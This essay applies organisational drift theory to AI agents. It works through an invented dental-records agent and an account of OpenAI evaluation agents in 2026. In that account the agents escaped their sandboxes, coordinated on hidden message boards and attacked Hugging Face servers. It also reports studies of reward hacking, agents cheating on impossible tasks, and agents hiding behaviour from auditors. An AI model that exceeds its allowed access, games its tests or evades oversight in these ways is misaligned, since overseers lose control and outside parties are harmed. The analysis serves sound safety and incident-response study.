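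A trained habit can also spread to behaviour that nobody rewarded. In *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to reward hack also scored worse on broader tests of misbehaviour, while models that never learned to hack did not. Models whose training prompts presented the hack as acceptable scored about as well on the broader tests as models that had never hacked. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

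One possible explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule learns something general about rules, whereas a model given permission learns only the hack. This matches the difference between a workaround and an openly granted exception. The permission has to be in the training prompts, though. When the researchers instead trained a model on documents describing reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, it stated that belief when questioned, but the wider misbehaviour still occurred. Inoculation also limits only the spread of the bad habit and doesn't remove the hack itself.

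A trained habit is harder to remove than a file. Shao and colleagues studied models that gave fewer safe answers after improving themselves by setting and solving their own programming tasks. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-improvement. By 25 July, OpenAI had stopped all training and use of its model and of the models derived from it. This takes the habit out of use, but the next model can learn it again if the faulty tasks are still in the training set.

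### How far agents resemble a workgroup

Theories of drift describe people, and one can object that agents are too different for them to apply. NASA's engineers spent years on the same joint, had reputations to protect and cared what their colleagues thought. An agent has no career, and one without memory reads the rule afresh on every run, so it can't grow tired of it as Snook's experienced staff did. On this view, a bad line in a skill file is just a software fault, and someone should fix it without calling it culture.

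In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) tested whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model, and gave every agent a coding task that it couldn't complete honestly. A fourth member, controlled by the researchers, either told the team chat that it had cheated and that "everyone does it", said that it had honestly reported the fault, or stayed silent. Because the researchers assigned this colleague at random, the results can't reflect agents choosing like-minded company, which has long been a problem in studies of human offenders.

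Agents cheated in 62.9% of cases beside a silent colleague, 66.2% beside one that cheated and 55.7% beside an honest one. A cheating colleague therefore raised the rate slightly, and an honest one lowered it somewhat more. The colleague's behaviour affected only models that didn't already consistently cheat or consistently avoid cheating. In the researchers' earlier work with the same seven models, two never cheated on such tasks and one always did. Which model a company chooses may therefore matter more than what its agents tell each other.

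Among agents that cheated, 13.7% also described cheating as normal after hearing the colleague's announcement, compared with 3.4% otherwise, and they often presented it as the team's norm. This looks like a small-scale version of Vaughan's process, but the colleague's message had supplied the idea, and an agent may repeat a phrase it has just read without its judgement having changed. Unlike the people in the theory, the agents engaged in twice as much forbidden discussion when their team was told that an auditor would read the chat, although Ozer and colleagues had predicted a decrease.

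Other differences make agents more prone to drift than people. In a human team, one member may object to a shortcut that the others accept. A hundred agents running on the same model are likely to respond to the same timeout in similar ways, and a copy that reviews their work may find the same reasoning convincing. Workarounds also spread more easily between agents. A nurse has to show a colleague how to get round a scanner, but a workaround saved in a skill file is immediately available to every agent that loads the file, and a habit learned in training is present in every customer's agents from the day the model is released.

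Snook's phrase "slow, steady" doesn't fit AI agents well. The shuttle programme took years to accept O-ring erosion, whereas the simulated service agent changed within about ten rounds. The social part of Vaughan's account doesn't apply either, since agents with no shared past can't develop a common view of a risk by debating it over many meetings. Any such view forms among the people who supervise them.

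Other parts of the theories fit agents well because they never depended on ambition or loyalty. Barkett and colleagues stress that normalisation of deviance can happen without villains. It needs a process that treats past success as permission, and a memory that keeps well-rated runs is such a process. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that the criterion for keeping updates may itself change, so a test could record every update and still miss the drift. NASA's reviewers had a similar problem when they judged each new case of erosion against a limit that earlier cases had helped to set.

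Structural secrecy also has a counterpart among agents, because a skill file passes on the steps but seldom the circumstances. An agent that loads the file can't ask the instance that wrote it what had gone wrong. Snook's point about ordinary conditions also applies, since agents gain most of their experience when nothing unusual happens and may then apply it when something does.

Agents are easier to correct than people in one respect. If the dental team deletes the skill that reuses old verification files, the next run won't load it, and the team can rerun old tasks to confirm that the agent's behaviour has changed. But the engineer who decided that a 24-hour-old file was good enough will still think so, and she may write the same shortcut into the agent's instructions the next time the tool times out.

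## How small deviations use up a safety margin

By August, the dental team has accepted day-old verification files, stopped reading routine changes and left the agent's access open. The clinics notice only that the service is faster. But each decision has reduced the safety margin, and together they have reduced it far more than anyone on the team would guess.

### Work between three boundaries

*Risk management in a dynamic society*, by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen (1997), gives a well-known account of how a safety margin shrinks. It describes an organisation's daily work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing the first means economic failure, and crossing the second means more work than the staff will accept. The third is the limit of safe performance, beyond which people can lose control of the work and cause an accident if they can't recover in time.

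Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Staff look for less laborious methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures move the work towards the limit of safe performance. Conditions and the way people do the job also keep changing, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. This variation alone would not move the work in any consistent direction, but under the two steady pressures the work will very likely migrate towards the limit. Safety campaigns counter this migration, but only while someone keeps them going.

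The dental team soon finds out when it nears either of the other boundaries. Clinics complain if a change has to wait until morning, and the team lead can count the hours she spends reading changes. She has no such signal to show how close the team is to losing records, so she has to guess. Rasmussen's diagram therefore separates the boundary people perceive from the real one.

Rasmussen also explains why the real boundary is hard to locate in a well-protected system. Designers of hazardous plants put several defences in line so that no single failure causes a disaster. If someone disregards one defence, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. How far one person can safely depart from the rules therefore depends on what people elsewhere have done to the other defences. His example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. Separate departments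 had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking, each trying to keep costs down, and none could see how the decisions would combine. Rasmussen argues that in such a state, normal variation in somebody's behaviour can set off the accident, and that if it hadn't, something else probably would have done so later.

He draws on court reports from Zeebrugge, Chernobyl and other disasters, so the migrations he studied had ended badly. His picture also has no scale, so an organisation can't use it to measure how far or how fast it has moved.

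### Deviations that settle

René Amalberti, a French doctor and safety researcher, built on Rasmussen's model to explain why many deviations never lead to an accident. In *Violations and migrations in health care* (2006), Amalberti, Vincent and colleagues describe how deviations from procedure appear, stabilise, and then either recede or progress to harm. They argue that organisations can manage these deviations but can't eliminate them. They also suggest that frequent violations may be a sign of a safe system, since people can only violate constraints that exist.

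In *Approaches to safety*, Amalberti (2022) describes the migration as a series of zones. Work starts in the safe space that professional standards define. It then moves into the "illegal-normal" zone, where everyday practice breaks the written rules and local managers allow it. The next zone is borderline conditions, which people tolerate only sometimes, under high pressure. Beyond that is conduct that nobody accepts, and then the accident. Reusing a 24-hour-old verification file is now illegal-normal for the dental team. Reusing a 30-hour-old file is still borderline, but it will become illegal-normal too if the team keeps allowing it.

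A deviation can stay in one zone for years. Amalberti (2013), in *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management*, notes that people who depart from the official model suffer no particular penalty for a long time, but says that this migration will "sooner or later" lead to incidents and accidents. That is almost bound to be true of any risk above zero, but it matters a great deal to the dental team whether "later" means two weeks or seventeen years.

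### Small steps with official approval

Dekker (2013), in *Drifting into failure*, lists the five features of drift from his 2011 book: scarcity and competition, small steps, sensitivity to starting conditions, unruly technology (whose behaviour in real use nobody can fully predict) and the contribution of the protective structure, meaning the regulators, boards and committees that are supposed to control risk.

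His airliner case shows several of these at work. In 2000, Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed into the Pacific after a mechanism in its tail broke. A nut moving along a threaded rod, the jackscrew, tilted the horizontal part of the tail, and the thread carried a load of about 5,000 pounds (2,300 kilograms). Without enough grease, the thread wears away. Mechanics protected it in two ways, by greasing it and by periodically measuring how much it had worn. Dekker traces how the intervals between these jobs grew:

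| Period | Hours of flight between greasings | Hours of flight between wear checks |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's early advice | 300–350 | 3,600 |
| 1985 | 700 | 5,000 |
| 1987 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 1988 | 1,000 | about 6,400 |
| 1991 | 1,200 | about 6,400 |
| 1994 | 1,600 | about 6,400 |
| 1996 | about 2,550 | about 9,550 |

After 1985, no single step lengthened the greasing interval by more than about 60%, yet by 1996 it was more than seven times the manufacturer's original figure. Several of the increases were indirect. Mechanics did the greasing at every second or every eighth routine service, for example, so the interval grew when the airline spaced out its services. The longer greasing and measurement intervals also compounded each other, because a thread with less grease can wear faster, and with rarer measurements that wear could go undetected for longer.

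The protective structure contributed to this. Committees of regulators, manufacturers, subcontractors and airlines developed the maintenance standards, and the regulator agreed to the longer gaps between wear checks. Dekker argues that such bodies can make an organisation's risk harder to see. Their members negotiate over what a warning sign means, and a regulator can come to partly share the regulated company's view of what is risky. The dental team's approval rule also hid a risk, because the engineer relied on it when he opened the agent's access.

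Official approval doesn't explain everything. The jackscrew recovered from the sea floor showed no evidence of adequate greasing even at the last scheduled date, so the mechanics may also have failed to meet the extended interval. And Dekker's five features do little to distinguish organisations heading for an accident, since almost every company faces competition and changes in small steps.

### The arithmetic of three checks

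Suppose the dental company has grown well beyond 300 database changes a month, and its agent now completes 10,000 runs. In one run in 1,000, the agent attempts something unsafe, such as merging the records of two different patients. The person approving changes misses one unsafe action in ten. The access limit fails to stop one in ten of the actions that person misses, because the agent's permissions for that job allow the harmful command. The backup is unusable one time in 20. The clinics permanently lose records only if all three checks fail. These figures are invented, and the calculation assumes for now that the checks fail independently.

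The expected number of lasting losses each month is the number of runs multiplied by the chance of an unsafe attempt and by the chance that each check misses it:

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005

This is a rate of 5 losses in 10 million runs, or one in about 17 years. When the team lead stops reading changes, the approval step's chance of missing an unsafe one rises from 0.1 to 1, assuming every unsafe change now passes as routine, and the loss rate rises tenfold. Permanent access raises it tenfold again. Then the company signs up more clinics, and the agent's work grows to 50,000 runs a month.

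| Stage | Unsafe attempts a month | Stopped before reaching the data | Undone from backup | Lasting losses a month | Chance of a quarter with no lasting loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three checks | 10 | 9.9 | 0.095 | 0.005 | 98.5% |
| Approval removed | 10 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 86% |
| Permanent access as well | 10 | 0 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 22% |
| Five times the runs | 50 | 0 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 0.06% |

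When the expected number of losses is small, the chance of seeing none is e raised to minus that number. With all the checks in place, the expected number over three months is 0.015, so the chance of seeing no losses is e^−0.015, or 98.5%.

After the team drops approval, the clinics are ten times more likely to lose records, but the team still has an 86% chance of a quiet quarter. A quiet quarter is only about 1.14 times as likely with approval as without it, so the team would need 22 in a row, or five and a half years, before quiet quarters alone favoured a working approval step by 20 to 1.

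People also find a period without losses reassuring, for reasons the earlier experiments on luck and rare losses showed. By the time a loss happens, the team may have removed another check.

The order of the decisions matters too. Removing the first check adds 0.045 losses a month, whether it is approval or the access limit. Removing the second adds 0.45, because less protection remains. The engineer who opened the access in July therefore added ten times as much risk as the team lead had in March, although his change would have added no more than hers if he had made it first. The growth in volume then added more risk than both changes, without anyone loosening a rule. Amalberti advises managers to keep track of the concessions they make and never to let concessions on safety accumulate over a long period. The arithmetic supports this advice, because the risk a concession adds depends on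 the ones before it.

The team's other records can also be misleading. The number of unsafe actions that its checks block falls from 9.9 a month to 9 and then to none, which would look like steady improvement while the risk rose a hundredfold. The number of backup restores does rise with the risk, from about one in ten months to nearly ten a month. But this helps only if the team recognises each restore as a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not, rather than seeing it as the backup doing its job.

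### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose the agent finishes a month of 10,000 runs without a lasting loss. Under the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, if n independent runs produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n per run.

The rule follows from the probability that all n runs succeed. If each run fails with probability p, this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n. If the failure rate were any higher, all n runs would succeed less than 5% of the time.

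For 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or three lasting losses a month at 10,000 runs a month. The month's record therefore can't rule out a loss rate 600 times the one the team designed for, or six times the one it reaches after removing two checks.

The team would need 6 million clean runs, or 50 years at 10,000 a month, to show with the same confidence that its losses are no more frequent than the original design allows. It would need 600,000 clean runs, or five years, to show that they are no more frequent than one in 20 months, the rate without approval. AI agents accumulate runs much faster than people do, and a company with a million runs a month could gather the 6 million in six months. But it would have to keep the model, the tools, the checks and everything else the same during that time.

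All three checks also contributed to the clean history. When the team lead decided in March that approval was unnecessary, she could point to months without a lost record, but approval had helped prevent losses in those months. The history would have looked much the same whether reviewers were stopping nine unsafe actions a month or none.

### When the checks depend on each other

Multiplying the miss rates is only valid if one check's failure doesn't make another's more likely. The dental team's design has never met this condition, because the access limit enforces the approval step. Suppose the engineer had opened the access while approval was still in place, and half of the agent's unsafe actions had then bypassed the approval system. Approval would miss that half and a tenth of the rest, or 55%. The expected losses would be 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.55 × 1 × 0.05, or 0.275 a month, which is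 55 times the original design's figure rather than the tenfold increase he would have expected.

The aircraft on Flight 261 had a similar weakness. The older DC-8 had two jackscrews, but its successors had one, with a tube running through it as the backup. When the thread gave way on Flight 261, the tube failed too.

The best-known case of people misjudging how failures are linked is from finance. Dekker's 2013 chapter describes how banks, ratings agencies and regulators relied on a formula called the Gaussian copula to estimate the chance that two pools of mortgages would both default. The formula combines each pool's chance of default using a single fixed number for how closely the two move together. When American house prices stopped rising, mortgages that had seemed like separate risks went bad at the same time. Dekker quotes the saying that "in a crisis, all correlations go to 1". He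 calls the formula the trigger of the recession. That puts a lot of blame on one equation, though he also says that the harm depended on the market that grew up around it.

The same formula applies to checks. If approval and the access limit each miss 10% of unsafe actions and fail independently, 1% of unsafe actions get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, about 3.2% do. If the two checks always fail together, 10% do, the same as with one check.

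An AI reviewer built on the same model as the agent can easily share its mistakes. Suppose the dental team restores approval by using such a reviewer, which catches nine out of ten unsafe changes in the team's own test. The agent, however, merges two patients because it takes a shared name as proof of a duplicate, and the reviewer may do the same. If the reviewer misses 60% of the agent's actual mistakes, compared with 10% in the test, it lets through six times as many unsafe changes as the test suggested. With the other two checks back in place, the team would expect 0.03 lasting losses a month instead of 0.005. A reviewer on the same model can still be useful, particularly if it sees information that the agent didn't use, such as the patients' birth dates. The team would have to test it on the agent's own mistakes to know whether it is.

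### When the runs and the model change

The rate of one unsafe attempt in 1,000 runs applies to one model in one set-up. If the dental team changed models and the rate rose as much as it did between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in the workplace tests, the expected losses would more than triple, even if every check stayed in place. A more capable model might also write more convincing requests, which would raise the approval step's miss rate. Runs with the old model provide little evidence about either change, so the count of clean runs has to restart from zero.

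The rule of three also assumes that runs are independent. An agent's runs often share a skill file, a memory or a broken tool, so they can go wrong together. In the extreme case, all the runs on a given day behave alike, and the month of 10,000 runs amounts to about 30 independent trials. Under the rule, up to 10% of days could then be bad. That is still three bad events a month, but each could involve over 300 runs.

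Clustering also makes a dangerous system look quieter. Suppose that, at the stage where the team expects 0.5 lasting losses a month, the losses arrive ten at a time because one faulty skill spoils ten jobs before anyone notices. The average stays the same, but the team now expects a cluster only once in 20 months. The chance of a quarter with no losses rises from 22% to 86%, the same as after the first loosening, when losses were a tenth as frequent.

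### Whether the margin was worth keeping

A manager could accept this arithmetic and still call the original margin wasteful. Rasmussen would partly agree, since he suggests that working close to a boundary whose position people know may be safer than requiring an excessive margin, which is likely to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure. Amalberti warns that when there are too many rules, breaking them becomes normal. He also argues that a system that follows its procedures too strictly can lose the ability to cope with surprises. Alaska Airlines at first measured thread wear every 2,500 hours, when the manufacturer asked for every 3,600. It could have extended the interval to 3,600 hours and still met the manufacturer's standard. But it went straight to 5,000, because it had tied the check to its major services and moved it to every second one.

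Whether a check is worth keeping depends on how many losses it prevents, how much work it takes to run, and how bad a loss would be. If a reviewer needs two minutes to read each change, 10,000 changes a month take about 333 hours. While the access limit and the backup work as designed, approval prevents 0.045 lasting losses a month, so the team spends about 7,400 hours reading for each loss it avoids. The team lead was right to stop the reviews if a loss means that a clinic re-enters a few days of appointments, but she might not have been if it means that a patient's allergy record disappears and a dentist gives the wrong drug.

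Approval may also have provided less protection than the design assumed. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed about 86% of the dangerous commands. If the dental team's reviewers did no better, the company was already losing records at an expected rate of 0.043 a month with approval in place. Dropping approval then raised the rate only to 0.05, so the team would never have had most of the safety margin it thought it had.

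But changing one check changes the value of the others. Once the engineer opened the agent's access in July, a working approval step would have prevented 0.45 losses a month, provided that the agent still submitted its changes. Reviewers would have spent about 740 hours reading for each loss prevented, down from 7,400. Even if the team lead was right to drop approval in March, she could have been wrong to leave it off in August, and nobody had told her that the agent's access had changed.

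## A test case: OpenAI's evaluation agents, May to July 2026

The dental team is fictional, so each step in its decline follows neatly from the one before, whereas real cases leave gaps. The fullest account of a real case involving agents concerns the escape of OpenAI's test agents in July 2026. Earlier sections used this case as evidence about how agents behave, but the account also covers what OpenAI's staff saw in the two months before the escape and what they decided to do about it.

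Nearly all of this comes from OpenAI, in its technical report and a blog post it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

### The events by date

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote a file to the company's package store on 20 April. The store supplied software to agents in many separate sandboxes, and OpenAI meant most of those agents to work in isolation. The notes that turned the store into a message board began on 12 May.

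By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw cases of unauthorised internet access and an agent using the message board. OpenAI doesn't name the team in either account, or say how the team interpreted the activity or whether the team told anyone.

A month later, on 26 June, agents taking the ExploitGym hacking test gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

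The agents remained active in the store for another week, and late on 4 July their traffic brought it down. While restoring it on 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that agents had taken administrator control. They took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. That day and the next, they removed the shared login from new research jobs, blocked the routes the agents had used and limited the requests agents could make. They also told the store's developer about the flaw. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or the significance of agents communicating.

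Six minutes into 8 July, UTC, an agent reached the public internet again. By that afternoon, agents had a new message board.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find information that would help them pass their test. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and copied some private data and software.

Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate its own research systems, and it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left. When it passed these on, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the breach. Drawing on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI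 accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI had asked about the attack as a possible victim three days before it learned that its own agents were responsible.

### What outside investigators could check

The main independent source is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 records of individual agents' runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

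METR confirms that, after the restart, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate used the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. It also finds that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked, and less to steal answers.

But METR can't confirm much about the staff. Its agreed period began on 26 June, and almost all the runs it read dated from 7 July or later. Its scope excluded the earlier training episodes, OpenAI's own investigation and the claims in OpenAI's report. METR therefore provides no independent evidence on the late-May sighting or on the reasons for the 27 June advice and the 7 July restart.

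METR acknowledges other limits. The records were so long that it had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but METR says it removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes this. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its drafting decisions, though it stands by its findings. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, found the limits of the investigation more frightening than the agents' behaviour.

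We therefore depend on OpenAI's account of what its staff decided. A company has little reason to invent a decision that embarrasses it, so the events it describes probably happened. It has more reason to be vague about motives. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post published the same day says "should have". In the post, OpenAI also admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

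### Which links the record supports

Several events in this history match parts of the theories of drift, but the published record usually shows what happened without establishing why.

| Link in the theory | What OpenAI documents | What remains inference |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that goes no further | A team saw the message board and disallowed internet access in late May | Whether the team reported it, and why the activity continued |
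| A deviation judged acceptable | On-call staff advised on 27 June against the need to stop | Their reasons, and whether earlier harmless cases had shaped them |
| Structural secrecy | Leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the board | How the information failed to reach them |
| Hidden coupling | Many separate sandboxes used one store and one login | Whether this arrangement departed from any rule |
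| Work resumed after a partial repair | Tests restarted on 7 July, and an agent was online within a day | Whether the schedule hurried the restart |

The advice of 27 June looks most like Vaughan's normalisation of deviance. At NASA, the calculated limit on O-ring damage led engineers to expect further damage. The label "cybersecurity test" could have had a similar effect on OpenAI's responders, because ExploitGym asks agents to break into software, so an alert traced to it can seem normal. But the test gave agents permission to attack only an assigned target, and the store wasn't one. The responders had enough information to recognise this, since they had established that agents were using the store to move through the network. They may have recognised it and thought the risk was small, or they may have doubted that they had the authority to stop a research run. OpenAI hasn't published their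 reasoning.

The evidence for structural secrecy is better. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the company knew in late May that models were exploiting a flaw to reach the internet, though only one team knew. By 27 June, the incident responders had also found the message board, but eight days later the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of it. Some information seems to have got lost within a single function at OpenAI, whereas in the shuttle programme it got lost between a NASA centre and its contractor, or between engineers and senior managers.

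This gap affected the repair. A leader who didn't know about the board would have seen a break-in through a known flaw, and closing the flaw was a sensible response. Had they known, they could have asked which methods the agents had already shared, and whether models trained during those weeks would try something similar in the rebuilt store. OpenAI acknowledges that when the tests resumed, nobody yet understood what the board meant for containing the agents.

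The shared login resembles the coupling in Snook's account, since anyone who inspected one sandbox would have found it isolated, while the store connected it to all the others. It isn't evidence of practical drift, because OpenAI gave it to the agents deliberately and nothing in the record shows that staff had relaxed a stricter rule to do so. The login stayed in place for about 40 days after the internal team's sighting and for eight days after the responders traced the June alert. Removing it was not enough, because agents found a way to write to the rebuilt store without logging in.

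Evidence about production pressure comes from outside OpenAI's accounts. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times report of 29 September. According to the Times, two employees emailed top executives months before the incident, worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The Times saw messages in which the employees raised these concerns. The employees, who weren't authorised to speak publicly, said no new security measures followed.

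If this account is right, it documents production pressure before the event on monitoring, the weakness that OpenAI later acknowledged. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. However, the emails were about monitoring in general and don't show that anyone had warned about a message board. The model behind most of the attack was also a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. So a release schedule can explain why nobody was monitoring it only if the same testing arrangements covered prototypes and models meant for release.

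### Four explanations of the incident

Many security practitioners think OpenAI neglected basic precautions. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), published by the cybersecurity research company IANS, collects the views of several who advise the company. One of them, Jake Williams, points out that OpenAI's security team knew agents were exploiting the store but added no monitoring to catch the next attempt. He calls this "nothing short of negligence". IANS's recommendations are mostly old rules for managing people and servers. It advises companies to treat agents like staff with privileged access, giving them as few permissions as possible, short-lived credentials and strict limits on outgoing traffic, and to define in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour counts as an incident.

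Even the store's developer hadn't known about the flaws the agents found, so it couldn't have repaired them beforehand. But security teams use several layers of defence because some flaws are unknown, and a monitor can detect an agent on the internet without identifying how it got there. OpenAI similarly says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim needs some caution, because an alert did reach responders two weeks before the breach and the test continued. Better monitoring helps only if the people who receive the alert are willing and able to stop the run.

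California makes a similar argument in a lawsuit. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Rob Bonta, the Attorney General, blames a culture that puts growth and speed before safety. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, he filed the case on 16 November 2026 and no court has ruled on it, so these remain allegations.

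Many AI safety researchers regard the incident primarily as a failure of alignment, because the models weren't trying to do what their developers wanted. On this view, sandboxes will always have holes, and the important question is why hundreds of agents looked for one. METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. One agent whose reasoning OpenAI published hesitated over whether the attack was authorised, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" on the board. Some agents refused to take part. Researchers who hold this view also expect agents to learn to hide their reasoning, which would make later incidents harder to catch and more damaging.

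The events of 8 July suggest that part of the problem lay in the models. OpenAI had rebuilt the store, removed the login and blocked the known routes, yet agents regained access to the internet and a message board within about a day. However, the same kind of model was far less likely to attack outside systems in OpenAI's production set-up, so training alone doesn't determine how a model behaves. The models' alignment also doesn't explain why people who had seen agents escape allowed the tests to continue.

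The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor combine the two views in an essay for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They agree with practitioners that OpenAI didn't take adequate precautions. They argue that existing norms for governing an organisation would have prevented the incident, as would known methods of control, by which they mean measures outside the model that limit what it can do. But they don't think controlling agents is a solved problem, because old methods will fail against more capable agents unless companies invest in new ones. They also think an extra dollar spent on control will probably do more good than one spent on alignment, and they want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

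Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They are somewhat reassured that rogue agents attracted wide attention while the agents were still bad at hiding and far from causing serious harm. The OpenAI case makes this a little less reassuring, because the behaviour was visible inside the company from late May but led to no decisive action until the store broke down.

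OpenAI gives a fourth explanation, that impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents came together in a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Each factor seems to have been necessary for an attack on this scale. OpenAI describes the attack as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

"Rare" is harder to defend, because all three conditions were standing features of the test. OpenAI had trained the main model to persist, the test included many tasks that no model had solved, and the store connected the agents. The message boards also reappeared. Agents were coordinating on a second copy of the store by 17 June, and METR found that they set up two boards on 8 July, about five hours apart. These weren't independent inventions, since OpenAI had trained the main model while the first board was running. But if the same conditions keep producing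 the same behaviour, their combination isn't much of a coincidence.

Smaller losses of control were apparently common. IBTimes UK reports, citing California's complaint, that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI identified those cases itself, and the figure is not a count of confirmed attacks. Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models broke into real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its reply to the lawsuit, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI said that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. If misbehaviour is common, OpenAI had more reason to expect a serious case and to decide beforehand when to stop a test, even if attacks of this size are rare.

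According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, David Robinson, who led OpenAI's work on safety transparency until he resigned, argues that the company effectively guarantees failures by fixing safety problems only after they appear. He thinks it should learn from nuclear engineering and aviation. The July repair fits his description, since staff closed the routes that agents had already used. Aviation has also drifted, however, as the maintenance intervals behind Flight 261 showed.

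Narayanan and Kapoor's reading explains more of the record than the others, because it accounts for both the weak containment and the decisions to carry on. It doesn't explain why a company that already had monitors and a security team didn't use them on its riskiest tests. Drift could explain this, and so could a decision to accept the risk.

### Drift or a failed response

Incident response means noticing a problem, judging how serious it is, containing it and deciding when to resume. It can fail even when an organisation's standards haven't changed, for example because someone misreads an alert or doesn't know whom to call. Drift would mean that staff had come to allow something they would once have stopped.

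On the published facts, the two months look more like a failed response than like practical drift or normalisation of deviance. At least three decisions went wrong, but nothing shows that the people who made the later ones knew about the earlier ones or relied on them. At NASA, by contrast, reviewers cited past O-ring erosion when they accepted more of it. There is also no sign that OpenAI's staff had gradually abandoned a written rule. After the incident, the company set out to define which agent behaviours require escalation and who can stop a run, so it probably had no clear rules on these points for staff to drift from.

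The reactions don't suggest growing tolerance either, because they became stronger with each sighting. We know of no action after the sighting in May. In June, staff investigated and let the test continue, and in July they took the store offline. But the July response followed an outage, and responders found the break-in only while restoring the service, much as the dental team would notice a failed database change before a missing backup.

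To argue that this was drift, one would have to look further back. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and that the rest take constant effort. People who deal with cheating agents every week can come to see an agent on a message board as one more example. OpenAI also says it ran its evaluations with fewer safeguards than its products have, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. That may have been a good reason to remove the filters that block hacking requests, but it is a weaker reason to leave out monitoring, which need not restrict the agent. If staff at first accepted the lack of monitoring as temporary and later stopped noticing it, that would be normalisation of deviance, but if nobody ever intended to monitor evaluations, it was a design mistake.

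The emails in the Times raise another possibility, that executives read a warning about monitoring and decided to put the schedule first. Drift theories explain how a safety margin can disappear without anyone deciding to give it up. A deliberate decision would be closer to what Vaughan expected to find at NASA than to what she found. One such decision wouldn't rule out drift, because an organisation that repeatedly puts the schedule first may stop noticing that it is making a choice. For now, the best-supported description is a failed response, made worse by structural secrecy, in a company that had left a known gap in its monitoring. Whether that gap opened through drift depends on what happened before May.

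### The problem of hindsight

The OpenAI case also raises a general objection to theories of drift. Anyone who looks back from an accident will find bent rules and missed warnings. The same search in an organisation that had no accident would probably find them too, but few people do that search. On this view, investigators call ordinary untidiness "drift" once they know that an accident followed.

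Suppose that one organisation in 20 is heading for a serious accident, and that investigators would find signs of drift in nine out of ten of those. If they would also find signs in eight out of ten of the other organisations, finding them raises the chance of an accident only from 5% to 5.6%. If they would find signs in just two out of ten of the others, the chance rises to 19%. Studies that begin with accidents can estimate how common the signs are in organisations that have accidents, but not how common they are in the others.

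The concept also fits almost any history, so it can't explain why one outcome occurred rather than another. A theorist can describe a loosened rule as drift, a tightened one as learning and an unchanged one as drift that has paused for a while. If OpenAI had stopped the test on 27 June and then suffered a breach in August by some other route, someone could have called the June decision a false reassurance.

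A warning also looks clearer in hindsight. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts its responders handled in June. If there were 50, all traced to hacking tests, and 49 led to no harm, then advising staff to let a test continue would have been right 98% of the time. But if most were harmless scans and only this one showed agents communicating outside their sandboxes, the responders had a good reason to treat it differently, even without knowing about Hugging Face.

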